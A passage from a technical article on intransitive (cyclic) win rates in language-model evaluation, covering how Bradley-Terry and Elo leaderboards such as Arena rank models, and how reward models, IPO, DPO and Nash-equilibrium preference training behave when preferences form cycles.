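As a control, Huang and colleagues kept the original wording and drew five answers per question from each model at temperature 1.0. The paraphrased prompts usually produced more cycles than this control. The researchers suggest that rewording exposes close contests, whereas random variation in the answers can turn a close contest into a clear win.

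The control comes close to testing whether random sampling causes cycles, but it doesn't isolate that cause, because the researchers counted cycles within sets of one answer per model. A consistent judge comparing three fixed answers never produces a cycle, however much the models' answers vary. A cycle caused by sampling appears only in win rates averaged over many answers to the same prompt.

None of these studies shows that random sampling has caused a cycle between real language models, although this is provably possible. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could choose one prompt and three models of similar strength, preferably with the patterns of success and failure that produce the strongest cycle. They would then draw many answers from each model and score each answer independently. Comparing these stored scores rules out a contradictory judge, because comparisons between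 individual answers can't form a cycle when each answer has a single fixed score.

Comparing every answer with all of the other models' answers would also reduce the number of answers needed. If ties are rare, a win rate of 5/9 would reach the 95% threshold with about 210 answers per model, instead of the 310 needed when each answer appears in only one comparison per pair of models.

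## What does a leaderboard report when win rates conflict?

A leaderboard sorts models by a single score, so it always produces an order, even when the win rates are intransitive. If three models form a cycle, every order contradicts at least one head-to-head result. Which result the leaderboard contradicts depends on the scoring method, the choice of opponents and the number of comparisons between each pair.

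### One baseline for every model

In the three-model example, each choice of baseline gives a different order, and every order contradicts a head-to-head result. With C as the baseline, for instance, B (win rate 5/9) ranks above A (4/9), although A beats B.

This happens in any cycle of three that includes the baseline, because the model that beats the baseline loses to the model that the baseline beats. The leaderboard never compares those two models directly, and it ranks them in the opposite order to their head-to-head result.

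Several well-known benchmarks use this design. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists 72 models. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a baseline, an early version of GPT-4. The top two models are o1-mini, with an average score of 0.791, and o1-preview, with 0.775. Their order depends entirely on how each did against the baseline.

Xu and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters by ranking their 20 models 20 times, using a different model as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two rankings. Some of this instability may come from small judging errors, which can swap two nearly equal models. Rankings can also differ when the win rates contain no cycle, and the researchers found no cycles here. Different baselines are certain to give the same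 order only if the win rates meet a stricter condition than transitivity, such as following the Bradley-Terry formula.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit matches

A Bradley-Terry leaderboard uses results against many opponents. To see how it combines them, suppose model i wins wᵢⱼ of its nᵢⱼ comparisons with model j, counting each tie as half a win. Fitting the model means finding the scores λ that make the observed results most probable, which are the scores that maximize

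ℓ = Σ (wᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ log pⱼᵢ),

where the sum covers every pair and pᵢⱼ is the predicted probability that i wins. If we raise λᵢ slightly, log pᵢⱼ rises at the rate 1 − pᵢⱼ and log pⱼᵢ falls at the rate pᵢⱼ. The slope of ℓ with respect to λᵢ is therefore

Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ) − wⱼᵢ pᵢⱼ] = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − nᵢⱼpᵢⱼ),

because wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ = nᵢⱼ. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives the fitting condition:

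Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼpᵢⱼ.

The left side is the number of comparisons that model i won, and the right side is the number that the fitted scores predict. The two totals must match for every model, even if the predicted wins against individual opponents differ from the actual ones.

In a balanced round robin, every pair of models has the same number of comparisons, n. Model i's predicted wins are then n times the sum of its predicted win rates against the others. Adding an imaginary match against itself, with a predicted win rate of 1/2, raises every model's sum by the same amount. The sum becomes

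F(λᵢ) = Σⱼ 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ)),

where j now runs over all the models, including i. F is the same function for every model and rises with λᵢ, so a model with a higher score has more predicted wins. Since predicted and actual wins are equal, the order is simply that of average win rates. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove this result. They also show that Elo ratings approach the same scores if the number of games grows and the updates shrink appropriately.

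In the three-model example, each model has a win rate of 5/9 against one opponent and 4/9 against the other. All three averages are 1/2, so the models tie and the fitted scores predict an even match for every pair. With a finite number of votes, chance will usually break the tie, and each model is equally likely to come first.

Some cycles produce unequal averages. If we rank Efron's dice in the same way, red comes first with an average win rate of 14/27, yellow and green tie at 1/2, and blue comes last with 13/27. Yet blue beats yellow, and yellow beats red, each with probability 2/3.

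A model that beats every other model can still miss first place in a round robin. Suppose A gives answers of utility 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise, B always gives 3, and C gives 2 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. A beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.54, and B beats C with probability 0.9. There is no cycle, and the natural order is A, B, C. But B ranks first, with an average win rate of 0.65 to A's 0.57, because it beats C much more often than A does.

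Tang and colleagues identify a condition that rules this out, which statisticians call strong stochastic transitivity. It requires a stronger model to do at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. The example violates it because A beats B but does worse than B against C.

### Adding a copy of a model

Because the order depends on average win rates, it also depends on which models are on the leaderboard. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of B to the three-model example. B and its copy have a win rate of 1/2 against each other, and the balanced round robin becomes:

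| | Against A | Against B | Against B's copy | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 5/9 | 5/9 | 4/9 | 14/27 |
| **B** | 4/9 | – | 1/2 | 5/9 | 1/2 |
| **B's copy** | 4/9 | 1/2 | – | 5/9 | 1/2 |
| **C** | 5/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | – | 13/27 |

Adding a second copy of B puts A first and C last, though no model changed, because A's wins over B and C's losses to B now count twice. The fitted scores put A about 10 Elo points above B and about 19 above C, even though C still beats A. Copying C instead would put B first, and copying A would put C first.

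As the number of copies of B grows, A's average win rate approaches 5/9 and C's approaches 4/9, their win rates against B alone. A leaderboard full of near-copies of one model therefore behaves much like one with a single baseline.

Copies would make no difference if the win rates followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The true scores would then predict every head-to-head win rate correctly, so they would meet the fitting condition for any set of opponents.

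### Unequal numbers of matches

Comparing some pairs more often than others has a similar effect. Suppose A and B meet ten times as often as either meets C. A's fitted score is then about 33 Elo points above B's, with C's halfway between them. The order A, C, B matches the result of the frequent matchup but reverses the other two.

Uneven matching can also produce the wrong order when the win rates are highly consistent. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, numbered from strongest to weakest, who satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Only four of the ten possible pairs play each other:

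| Matchup | Stronger player's win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.99 |
| 2 against 4 | 0.70 |
| 3 against 5 | 0.99 |
| 4 against 5 | 0.51 |

Player 3 beats player 5 so often that the formula places it 4.60 points higher on the λ scale. Player 2 never meets player 5, so its lead over player 5 depends on its results against player 4 and is only 0.89. Player 3 therefore ranks above player 2 and is predicted to win about 98% of their games, but player 2 would actually win 60% of them.

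More games between the same pairs would not help. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the estimated ranges were 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2's score and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3's. These ranges account for chance in the results but not for the missing matchups.

Matching is uneven on real leaderboards too. In the Chatbot Arena data that Tang and colleagues studied, stronger models tended to face stronger opponents, and the correlation between paired models' ratings was 0.37.

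### Round robins for language-model judges

Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin and fit a Bradley-Terry model to its results. They count the judge's probabilities as fractional wins, so a preference of 0.8 gives one model 0.8 of a win and the other 0.2. To test the method, they compared its ranking of the 20 models with Chatbot Arena's.

They measured agreement with two rank correlations. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the models' rank numbers. The researchers also repeated the test with AlpacaEval's correction for judges' preference for longer answers:

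| Method | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| Single baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The round robin improved agreement in both cases, but correcting for length helped much more. With the correction, the round robin reduced the net number of disagreements by only four pairs, a small difference for a test with 20 models. Chatbot Arena also uses a Bradley-Terry fit, so some of the extra agreement may come from the shared scoring method.

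In a full round robin, adding a model to a leaderboard, for a total of M models, requires comparing it with M − 1 opponents instead of one baseline. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament with fewer comparisons, called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). Like a binary search, it uses each result to choose the next opponent, picking from models close to the new model's estimated strength. This takes about log₂ M opponents, or 5 instead of 19 on a leaderboard of 20 models.

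In their tests without the length correction, SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round robin did, and better than the single baseline. SWIM concentrates comparisons on close pairs, whose order is hardest to determine. But it leaves many pairs without a direct comparison, so its scores rely on the Bradley-Terry formula to infer the missing results. Tang and colleagues' example shows how that inference can go wrong.

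### Ratings that resist copies

A round robin still counts every copy as a separate opponent. Game theory offers a way to avoid this, using a game in which two players each secretly choose a model and the player whose model gives the better answer wins. In the three-model example, this game is like rock-paper-scissors. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose each model with probability 1/3.

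We can rate each model by its win rate against the equilibrium mix of opponents. All three models score 1/2. Adding a copy of B doesn't change these scores, because the players still choose A and C with probability 1/3 each and split the remaining third between B and its copy.

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) develops a version of this idea that also resists distortion from copied prompts. In its three-player game, a "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and the king scores when its model gives the better answer. The third player chooses the prompt and scores when one model's answer is clearly better than the other's. A model's rating is how much the king's expected score would change if the king switched to that model while the other players kept their equilibrium strategies.

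Such a game can have many equilibria, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. A common rule favours strategies that spread probability as evenly as possible, but it gives a model with five copies five times the starting weight of a model with one. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a measure that treats identical choices as one.

They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both the judge and one of the models. On the original prompts, the method's ranking was close to Elo's, with a few models moving by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply after 250 copies, but it stayed first under the game-based ratings even after 500. The experiment copied only prompts, though the mathematical guarantee also covers copied models.

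The guarantee applies to exact copies. With near-copies, the rankings changed gradually in their tests.

The method needs results for every pair of models on every prompt. The experiment used eight judgments per comparison, or 544,000 in total. Liu and colleagues say that the calculation can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, but that going further would be difficult. The ranking also depends on the kind of equilibrium used. Under a looser definition that lets the players coordinate their choices, three models tied for first.

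Ignoring repetition also discards information. If many users ask the same question, the question may matter more, and an average over prompts reflects this. Game-based ratings instead give most weight to a small set of prompts that separate the strongest models, so they don't measure which model would do best on a typical user's prompt.

Liu and colleagues argue that their game-based ratings give developers better incentives than Elo does. They simulated developers who repeatedly added whichever model would get the highest rating. The new models improved across a wider range of skills under the game-based ratings than under Elo, where they improved mainly in the skill that the prompts tested most often.

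### Ratings that allow cycles

Another approach is to give each model more than one number, so that the ratings can represent a cycle. Tang and colleagues tested a method that gives model i two lists of numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ. In the simplest version, each list has one entry and the predicted probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ)).

If v is 1 for every model, the exponent is just uᵢ − uⱼ, and we get the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Other values allow cycles. In the three-model example, we can set (u, v) to about (0.51, 0) for A, (−0.25, 0.44) for B and (−0.25, −0.44) for C. These points are evenly spaced around a circle. The formula then predicts a win rate of about 5/9 for A against B, B against C and C against A, matching the example.

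These ratings describe the cycle, but they don't provide a ranking. A leaderboard that used them would still need a separate rule for turning their predictions into an order.

They also need more data. Tang and colleagues compared several methods on eight datasets of games and model comparisons. Their statistical tests rejected the Bradley-Terry model for all eight. Even so, Elo or one of two similar systems, Glicko and TrueSkill, gave the best predictions on seven. The results for four of the datasets were:

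| Dataset | Average games per player | Elo | Ratings that allow cycles | Separate record for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

The figures are average prediction errors, so lower is better, and giving each player a 50% chance in every match would produce an error of 0.693. Tang and colleagues divide the error into two parts. One part remains even with the best possible ratings, because the formula doesn't fit the game perfectly. The other arises because the ratings have to be learned from the games played so far. A more flexible formula reduces the first part but increases the second. Elo therefore tends to do best when each player has few games, and flexible ratings can predict better when there are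 many.

Chatbot Arena has plenty of votes per model, but even the best possible flexible ratings fitted those votes hardly any better than the best Bradley-Terry scores. So the Bradley-Terry model is not exactly right for these votes, but the departures from it are too small to matter much for prediction. This agrees with Bakshi and colleagues' finding that cycles seem to matter little in Arena's text comparisons.

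But good predictions don't guarantee a correct order. In the three-model example, Bradley-Terry scores predict 1/2 for every pair. Their average prediction error is 0.693, compared with 0.687 for the true win rates. A prediction test would show only this small gap, even though the models form a perfect cycle.

### How Arena ranks models in late 2026

Arena, the largest public leaderboard based on human votes, still uses a Bradley-Terry fit. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models and about 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. That lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 51% and is smaller than the 10-point lead that A gained from the copy of B.

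Some pairs of models meet in more battles than others. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that public models usually have equal chances of selection, but that new and leading models may appear more often. In a mid-November Arena table, the top model had 4,273 votes, while some older models had more than 150,000.

Arena corrects for this by giving less weight to battles that occur more often, and it says this keeps its scores unbiased whatever the selection probabilities. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates the current weighting scheme to July 2025. Weighting can't correct for pairs that never meet, however. A model that Arena has retired from battles can't face models that arrive later, so the Bradley-Terry formula has to link them through other opponents.

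Weighting by frequency doesn't remove the effect of similar models either. The November list has eight entries for versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2, and lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 with and without a high reasoning setting. Arena limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, but its published method includes no similar adjustment for near-copies of models.

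Developers that release many near-copies of a model could have an advantage, because their best version may gain from being listed with its weaker relatives. Liu and colleagues found that their three top-ranked models all benefited most from comparisons with models in their own families. Bakshi and colleagues also found that votes between related models are more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The gain is probably small on Arena, where the formula predicts most results well.

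Arena also adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula to correct for known biases. One set adjusts for the style of the answers. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. In May 2026, Arena added two terms that estimate these effects to keep them from distorting the scores.

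Arena now gives every model a unique rank, even when scores are very close. It also shows a "rank spread", the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. In the mid-November table, the top model had a score of 1,526 ± 10. Two other models had intervals reaching above 1,516, so its rank spread was 1 to 3.

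The rank spread shows uncertainty from the limited number of votes, but it can't reveal a cycle. In a balanced round robin of the three-model example, all three models would typically have overlapping intervals and a rank spread of 1 to 3. Three equally good models with no cycle would look the same. If a copy of B were added, then with enough votes A would have a rank spread of exactly 1, even though C beats A.

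Only the head-to-head win rates can distinguish these cases. They aren't among the main columns that Arena's help pages describe, which are rank, rank spread, score, votes and price. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the code behind the leaderboard, and anyone can calculate win rates from the votes that Arena releases, but those are only a fraction of the total. Even the full set of text votes would average only about 100 for each of the roughly 91,000 possible pairs of models, fewer than the 310 needed to distinguish a win rate of 5/9 from 1/2.

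Some smaller projects do publish the full table. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, from an academic arena, shows each model's win rate against every other model and the number of decisive battles used to calculate it. Readers can therefore look for cycles and check whether each result has enough votes to be reliable. The page leaves out ties, which changes the win rates but not which model is ahead in each pair.

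## What do reward models and preference training make of these comparisons?

Developers use pairwise comparisons to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on the comparisons to give each answer a single score, then train the language model to raise its average score. Win rates calculated from these scores can form a cycle, even though average scores can't. Training can therefore raise a model's average score while lowering its win rate against a rival.

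### One score per answer

Suppose a Bradley-Terry rater with b = 1 judges the answers in the three-model example. With enough data, a reward model can reproduce this rater's preferences exactly by giving the nine answers scores of 1 to 9. A, B and C then tie with an average reward of 5, but applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the same scores gives the weak cycle calculated earlier. Both results are correct, because the average and the win rate summarize the scores in different ways.

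Munos and colleagues object that reward models can't capture intransitive preferences because they give each policy a single score. Average reward does give each policy a single score, and no set of scores can make three individual answers beat one another in a circle. But the scores of individual answers can imply a cycle between models that sample their answers, and this cycle disappears only when we compare the models by average reward.

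### What the scores measure

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model can recover more than the order of the answers. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the best-fitting scores then reproduce the true preference probability of every pair that appears in the data. Those probabilities determine the differences between scores, but not the scores themselves, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

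For a rater with sharpness b, the score of an answer with utility u is therefore bu plus a constant, so score differences are utility gaps in units of the rater's noise. A score difference of 2 could mean a utility gap of 2 judged with b = 1, or a gap of 1 judged with b = 2.

These units matter when we average over prompts. Suppose the utility of model X's answers is higher than that of model Y's by 1 on one prompt, where b is 3, and lower by 2 on another, where b is 1. Y has the higher average utility. But X's lead on the first prompt is 3 units of reward and its deficit on the second is 2, so X has the higher average reward.

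Raters who always prefer one answer to another reveal less. The formula can match their choices only with an infinite difference in scores, as Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Each increase in the difference improves the fit a little, so the difference keeps growing until something else stops it.

Usually that is regularization, which includes any device that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, such as a penalty on large scores or stopping training early. Suppose a reward model scores just two answers, the rater always prefers the first, and training adds a penalty of c/2 times the sum of the squared scores. The fitted gap g then satisfies g(1 + eᵍ) = 2/c:

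| Penalty, c | Fitted gap | Predicted chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 99.7% |

The gaps depend only on the developers' choice of c, not on the utilities, so they would be the same whether the first answer was slightly better or saved the user's life.

As a result, average reward may not rank models in the same order as average utility. Earlier, relabelling the nine utilities gave each of A, B and C the highest average in turn without changing any votes. A reward model trained in the same way on those votes would give the same scores each time, so its ranking of the three models would be wrong for some of the relabellings.

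Real raters probably fall between these extremes. Their mistakes on close pairs give some information about small gaps. But when every rater agrees that one answer is better, more votes can't show how much better it is. This problem is more common when each pair gets few votes. A single vote is always unanimous, and if raters prefer one answer 80% of the time, three independent votes will still all favour it about half the time.

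### The answers used in training

If the raters' choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the fitted rewards also depend on which answers the developers sampled for comparison. Munos and colleagues prove this by first showing that the best-fitting rewards must reproduce each answer's average win rate against the sampled answers. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard meets the same condition for each model.

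Suppose the fit predicts the wrong win rate for answer y against answer y′. Because the fit matches y's average win rate across the training answers, its errors for y must cancel out. If the developers sample y′ more often, the error against y′ gets more weight and the errors no longer cancel. The reward model's scores must then change to fit the new data, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

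The rater who picks the worse answer 20% of the time, whatever the gap, provides an example. Take three answers with utilities 1, 2 and 3. The better answer wins 80% of the time in every pair. The Bradley-Terry formula can't match this, because two steps of 80% would imply that the best answer beats the worst 94% of the time. If we set the middle answer's score to zero, the best fits are:

| Answers in the training data | Score of the worst | Score of the middle | Score of the best |
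|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | −0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Almost only the middle and best | −0.84 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Almost only the worst and middle | −1.39 | 0 | 0.84 |

Suppose a steady model always gives the middle answer, and a variable model gives the worst or the best with equal probability. Their average utilities are equal, and each has a win rate of 1/2 against the other. Their average rewards are also equal with the first set of training data, but the variable model's average reward is 0.28 higher with the second set and 0.28 lower with the third.

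According to Pukdee and colleagues, training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. It therefore fits common comparisons well at the expense of rare ones.

A perfect fit doesn't guarantee a meaningful score. Suppose developers use no raters. Instead, they draw one answer from a strong model and another independently from a weak one, and always label the strong model's answer as the winner. The Bradley-Terry formula then fits exactly, and an answer's score is the natural logarithm of its probability under the strong model divided by its probability under the weak one. An answer that the strong model gives ten times as often as the weak one gets a score of log 10, or about 2.3, even if it is a bad answer.

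A preference model avoids some of these problems. It takes two answers together and predicts which one a rater would choose. Munos and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, its predictions don't depend on how often each answer was sampled. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on kinds of answers that were rare in its training data. They expect this advantage over a reward model to matter most when developers repeatedly retrain a language model and collect comparisons of its new answers, because a reward model then has to be relearned each time.

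### When the objectives agree

If training could make a model give any answer we liked, always giving the best answer would be the right policy by every measure under one shared utility. The best of the nine answers in the three-model example is the one worth 9. A model that always gives it has the highest possible average utility, beats A with probability 5/6, and beats B and C every time.

Zhang and Ranganath prove a similar result for Bradley-Terry raters. Maximizing average reward leads to the same policy as maximizing the win rate against any chosen opponent, so that policy does as well as possible against all of them. Every model in a cycle must therefore sometimes give less than the best answer.

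Real training is never this free. A language model can't give an ideal answer to every prompt, and developers deliberately limit how far training can move it. They usually subtract a penalty from the average reward:

average reward − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, usually the version training started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's answers. It is zero when the two models are the same and grows as π makes answers more likely than π_ref did. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps preserve the model's other abilities and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

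### Higher reward, lower win rate

Under such limits, the policy with the highest average reward can lose to another permitted policy. The three answers described earlier, with Bradley-Terry scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, come from an example by Munos and colleagues. Suppose a policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second, but can give the third with any frequency.

If it gives the third answer with probability q, its average reward is

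(1 − q) × (log 9)/3 + q × log 2 ≈ 0.73(1 − q) + 0.69q.

This is highest at q = 0, so maximizing reward leads to a mixed policy that gives the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. The third answer beats the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 2/11. Always giving it therefore beats the mixed policy with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99.

Always giving the third answer also beats every other policy the constraint allows. The two objectives lead to different policies because the second answer's high score counts in full towards the average, but no score can raise a win probability above 1.

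A penalty can have much the same effect as the strict constraint. Munos and colleagues suggest a policy that first decides how often to give the third answer and then divides the remaining probability between the other two. If the reference policy divides it 2 to 1, a strong penalty on this second step keeps the division close to that ratio.

The margin in this example is tiny, but larger disagreements are easy to construct. If the rewards equal the utilities, L has a higher average reward than J but loses to it in 11/18 of comparisons.

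### Maximizing the win rate against a fixed opponent

Azar and colleagues describe a family of training objectives that includes average reward and win rate. Each objective transforms the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to a fixed opponent's answer, averages the result, and subtracts the divergence penalty. If the transformation is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, maximizing the objective is equivalent to maximizing average reward with the same penalty.

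The log-odds rise steeply near certainty, so raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9933 counts as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60. Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable and propose using the probability itself. The objective is then the ordinary win rate against the fixed opponent, minus the penalty. They call the method identity preference optimization (IPO), after the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged.

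If μ is the opponent, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the optimal policy as

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y beats μ)/τ).

Maximizing average reward leads to the same formula, with the reward of y in place of its win rate. IPO therefore uses an answer's win rate against μ as its reward. This win rate is the function G from the earlier discussion of fixed opponents. It lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the sizes of the utility gaps.

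Suppose A is both the reference model and the opponent. With τ = 0.2, IPO raises the probability of A's best answer from 1/3 to 82%, whether that answer is worth 9 or 90. Maximizing average utility with τ = 5 raises it to 62% if the answer is worth 9, but to almost 100% if it is worth 90. IPO is therefore safer if the 90 is an artefact of how the reward model was fitted, but it gives the answer no extra probability if it really is that much better.

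Because the win rate is bounded, the penalty in IPO still works when raters are unanimous. The same is not true of direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities instead of training a separate reward model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and raters always prefer the first. The best fit under DPO never gives the second answer, however large τ is. If the opponent also gives both answers equally often, IPO gives the first answer 62% of the time when τ = 1 and 99.3% when τ = 0.1.

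Azar and colleagues suggest that training with a separate reward model can be more robust than DPO partly because regularization keeps the reward model's scores finite, which keeps the language model closer to the reference model.

However, IPO depends on the choice of opponent. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the opponent's mix of answers can change which answer gains the most probability. For some sets of preferences without a cycle, the best answer can rank anywhere except last, depending on the opponent.

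This can't happen to individual answers when all raters share one utility and either judge perfectly or follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A better answer then does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, and Chen and colleagues prove that IPO keeps the answers in the right order. The three-model example shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to whole models.

### Nash equilibrium

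The remaining approach, which Munos and colleagues call Nash learning from human feedback, lets the opponent vary. It seeks a policy whose lowest win rate against any permitted opponent is as high as possible. A policy has a win rate of 1/2 against itself, so the lowest can't be above 1/2. If the permitted policies include all mixtures of the available ones, some policy reaches exactly 1/2. That policy is a Nash equilibrium of the same two-player game that can be used to rate models, in which each player chooses a policy.

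To see how the three objectives differ, suppose developers can use only A, B, C or a random mixture of them:

| Objective | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest average utility, original values | A, B and C tie |
| Highest average utility, when the 9 is worth 90 | A |
| Highest win rate against A | C |
| Highest win rate against B | A |
| Highest win rate against C | B |
| Nash equilibrium, for any values in the same order | A, B and C, each with probability 1/3 |

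The equilibrium policy picks one of the three models at random for each prompt. Each model has a win rate of exactly 1/2 against this mixture, so none can beat it. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium must be a mixture whenever no option wins a majority against every alternative.

This protection can lower average utility or make dangerous answers more likely. If the utility of 9 is raised to 90, A averages 32 and the equilibrium mixture averages only 14. If the two worst answers recommend a dangerous dose, C never gives either of them, but the mixture gives one 2/9 of the time. Both results occur because the equilibrium guards against losing comparisons, and a loss counts the same whether the losing answer is slightly worse or fatal.

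*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that the Nash objective is more pessimistic than maximizing reward, because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent. This may not suit language model training, since a user who asks for advice usually has no opponent in mind.

The case for the equilibrium is stronger when people disagree. In another example from Munos and colleagues, the combined preferences of three almost equal groups of raters form a cycle over three answers. A policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward gives one answer every time, and a tiny change in the sizes of the groups can switch it to another. The equilibrium policy gives each answer with probability near 1/3, and these probabilities change only gradually as the group sizes change. If all raters share one utility and the policy is free to choose any answer, the equilibrium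 is to give the best answer every time.

### Training in rounds

Developers often train in rounds, comparing each new version of a model with the last. If the win rates form a cycle, every round can succeed without any overall progress. Suppose the developers start with A and in each round choose the available model with the highest win rate against the current one. They replace A with C, C with B, and B with A. Each new model has a win rate of 5/9 against its predecessor, but after three rounds the developers have A again.

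Chen and colleagues show that repeated IPO can go round a cycle in the same way. They analyse three options that beat one another in a circle, each with probability ½ + a. Their options are single answers, but the mathematics also applies to a system that adjusts how often it uses each of three models. The even mixture is a balance point, but the system moves away from it in growing oscillations if

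α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

Here α measures how closely the reference model follows the latest version, from 0 (always the original) to 1 (always the latest). λ is the share of comparison answers that come from the latest version. In the three-model example, a is 1/18. If the reference always follows the latest version (α = 1), any use of the latest version's answers makes the balance unstable. If the reference never changes (α = 0) and all the comparison answers come from the latest version (λ = 1), oscillation starts only when τ is below about 0.03.

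Chen and colleagues also ran these updates for 3,000 rounds on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on several qualities. For each pair of answers, they picked one quality at random as the criterion, which produced 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with strongly consistent orders. On the tables with cycles, larger values of α or λ/τ generally led to stronger oscillations. On the consistent tables, larger values made the policy give the best answer almost every time. The calculations used small tables and no language model, and the cycles came from mixing criteria. The results show what repeated training would do on preferences that contain a cycle, but not how often such preferences occur in training.

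Methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium have to avoid this circling. One solution is to average over all the versions, because the average can converge even when the latest version keeps changing. But keeping many versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage. Munos and colleagues instead compare the current model's answers with those of a blend of the current and original models. They prove that, in an idealized setting, the latest version itself approaches the equilibrium of the game with a divergence penalty, and that after T rounds its divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

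### Experiments with language models

In their summarization experiment, Munos and colleagues compared 14 models in pairs. The best model, which trained against itself with a small amount of the original model mixed in, beat all the others. Its win rate against a model trained on average reward was 0.598. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites this result and adds that the method requires solving a harder optimization problem, in which one policy maximizes what another minimizes. Munos and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't show which objective is better, because the two approaches used different learned models of human preferences and they did not tune the settings.

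Their table also shows that we can learn little about a model from its win rate against one opponent. They trained one model, a specialist, to beat the original model, and it did so 94.3% of the time. The model trained on average reward beat the original 99.0% of the time and the specialist 85.2% of the time. The specialist may have fallen short of 99.0% because, once a model wins nearly every comparison, the few remaining wins are worth less than the extra divergence penalty.

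The same table contains a cycle. A model trained only against itself beats one of the averaged models with probability 0.512. The averaged model beats the one trained on average reward with probability 0.510, which in turn beats the first model with probability 0.511. Distinguishing win rates like these from 1/2 would take roughly 7,000 to 10,000 comparisons per pair, so the cycle may well be due to chance.

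In later experiments, Zhang and Ranganath compared methods that directly maximize some form of win rate, among which they include average-reward training. These methods did worse in practice than their theoretical advantages would suggest, because they are hard to optimize. The success of the optimization predicted a model's performance better than the choice of objective did. They recommend running such methods several times with different random seeds. For DPO, where a better training loss doesn't always mean a better win rate, they recommend measuring the win rate during training and keeping the version that does best.

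*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, November 2026) reports an independent test of one Nash method, Direct Nash Optimization. In theory, the method rewards each answer by its win rate against the current model's own answers, and the average of all the model's versions approaches the equilibrium. In the simpler practical version, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a stronger "teacher" model adds one, and a judge rates them all. The method then applies DPO to pairs of answers with clearly different ratings.

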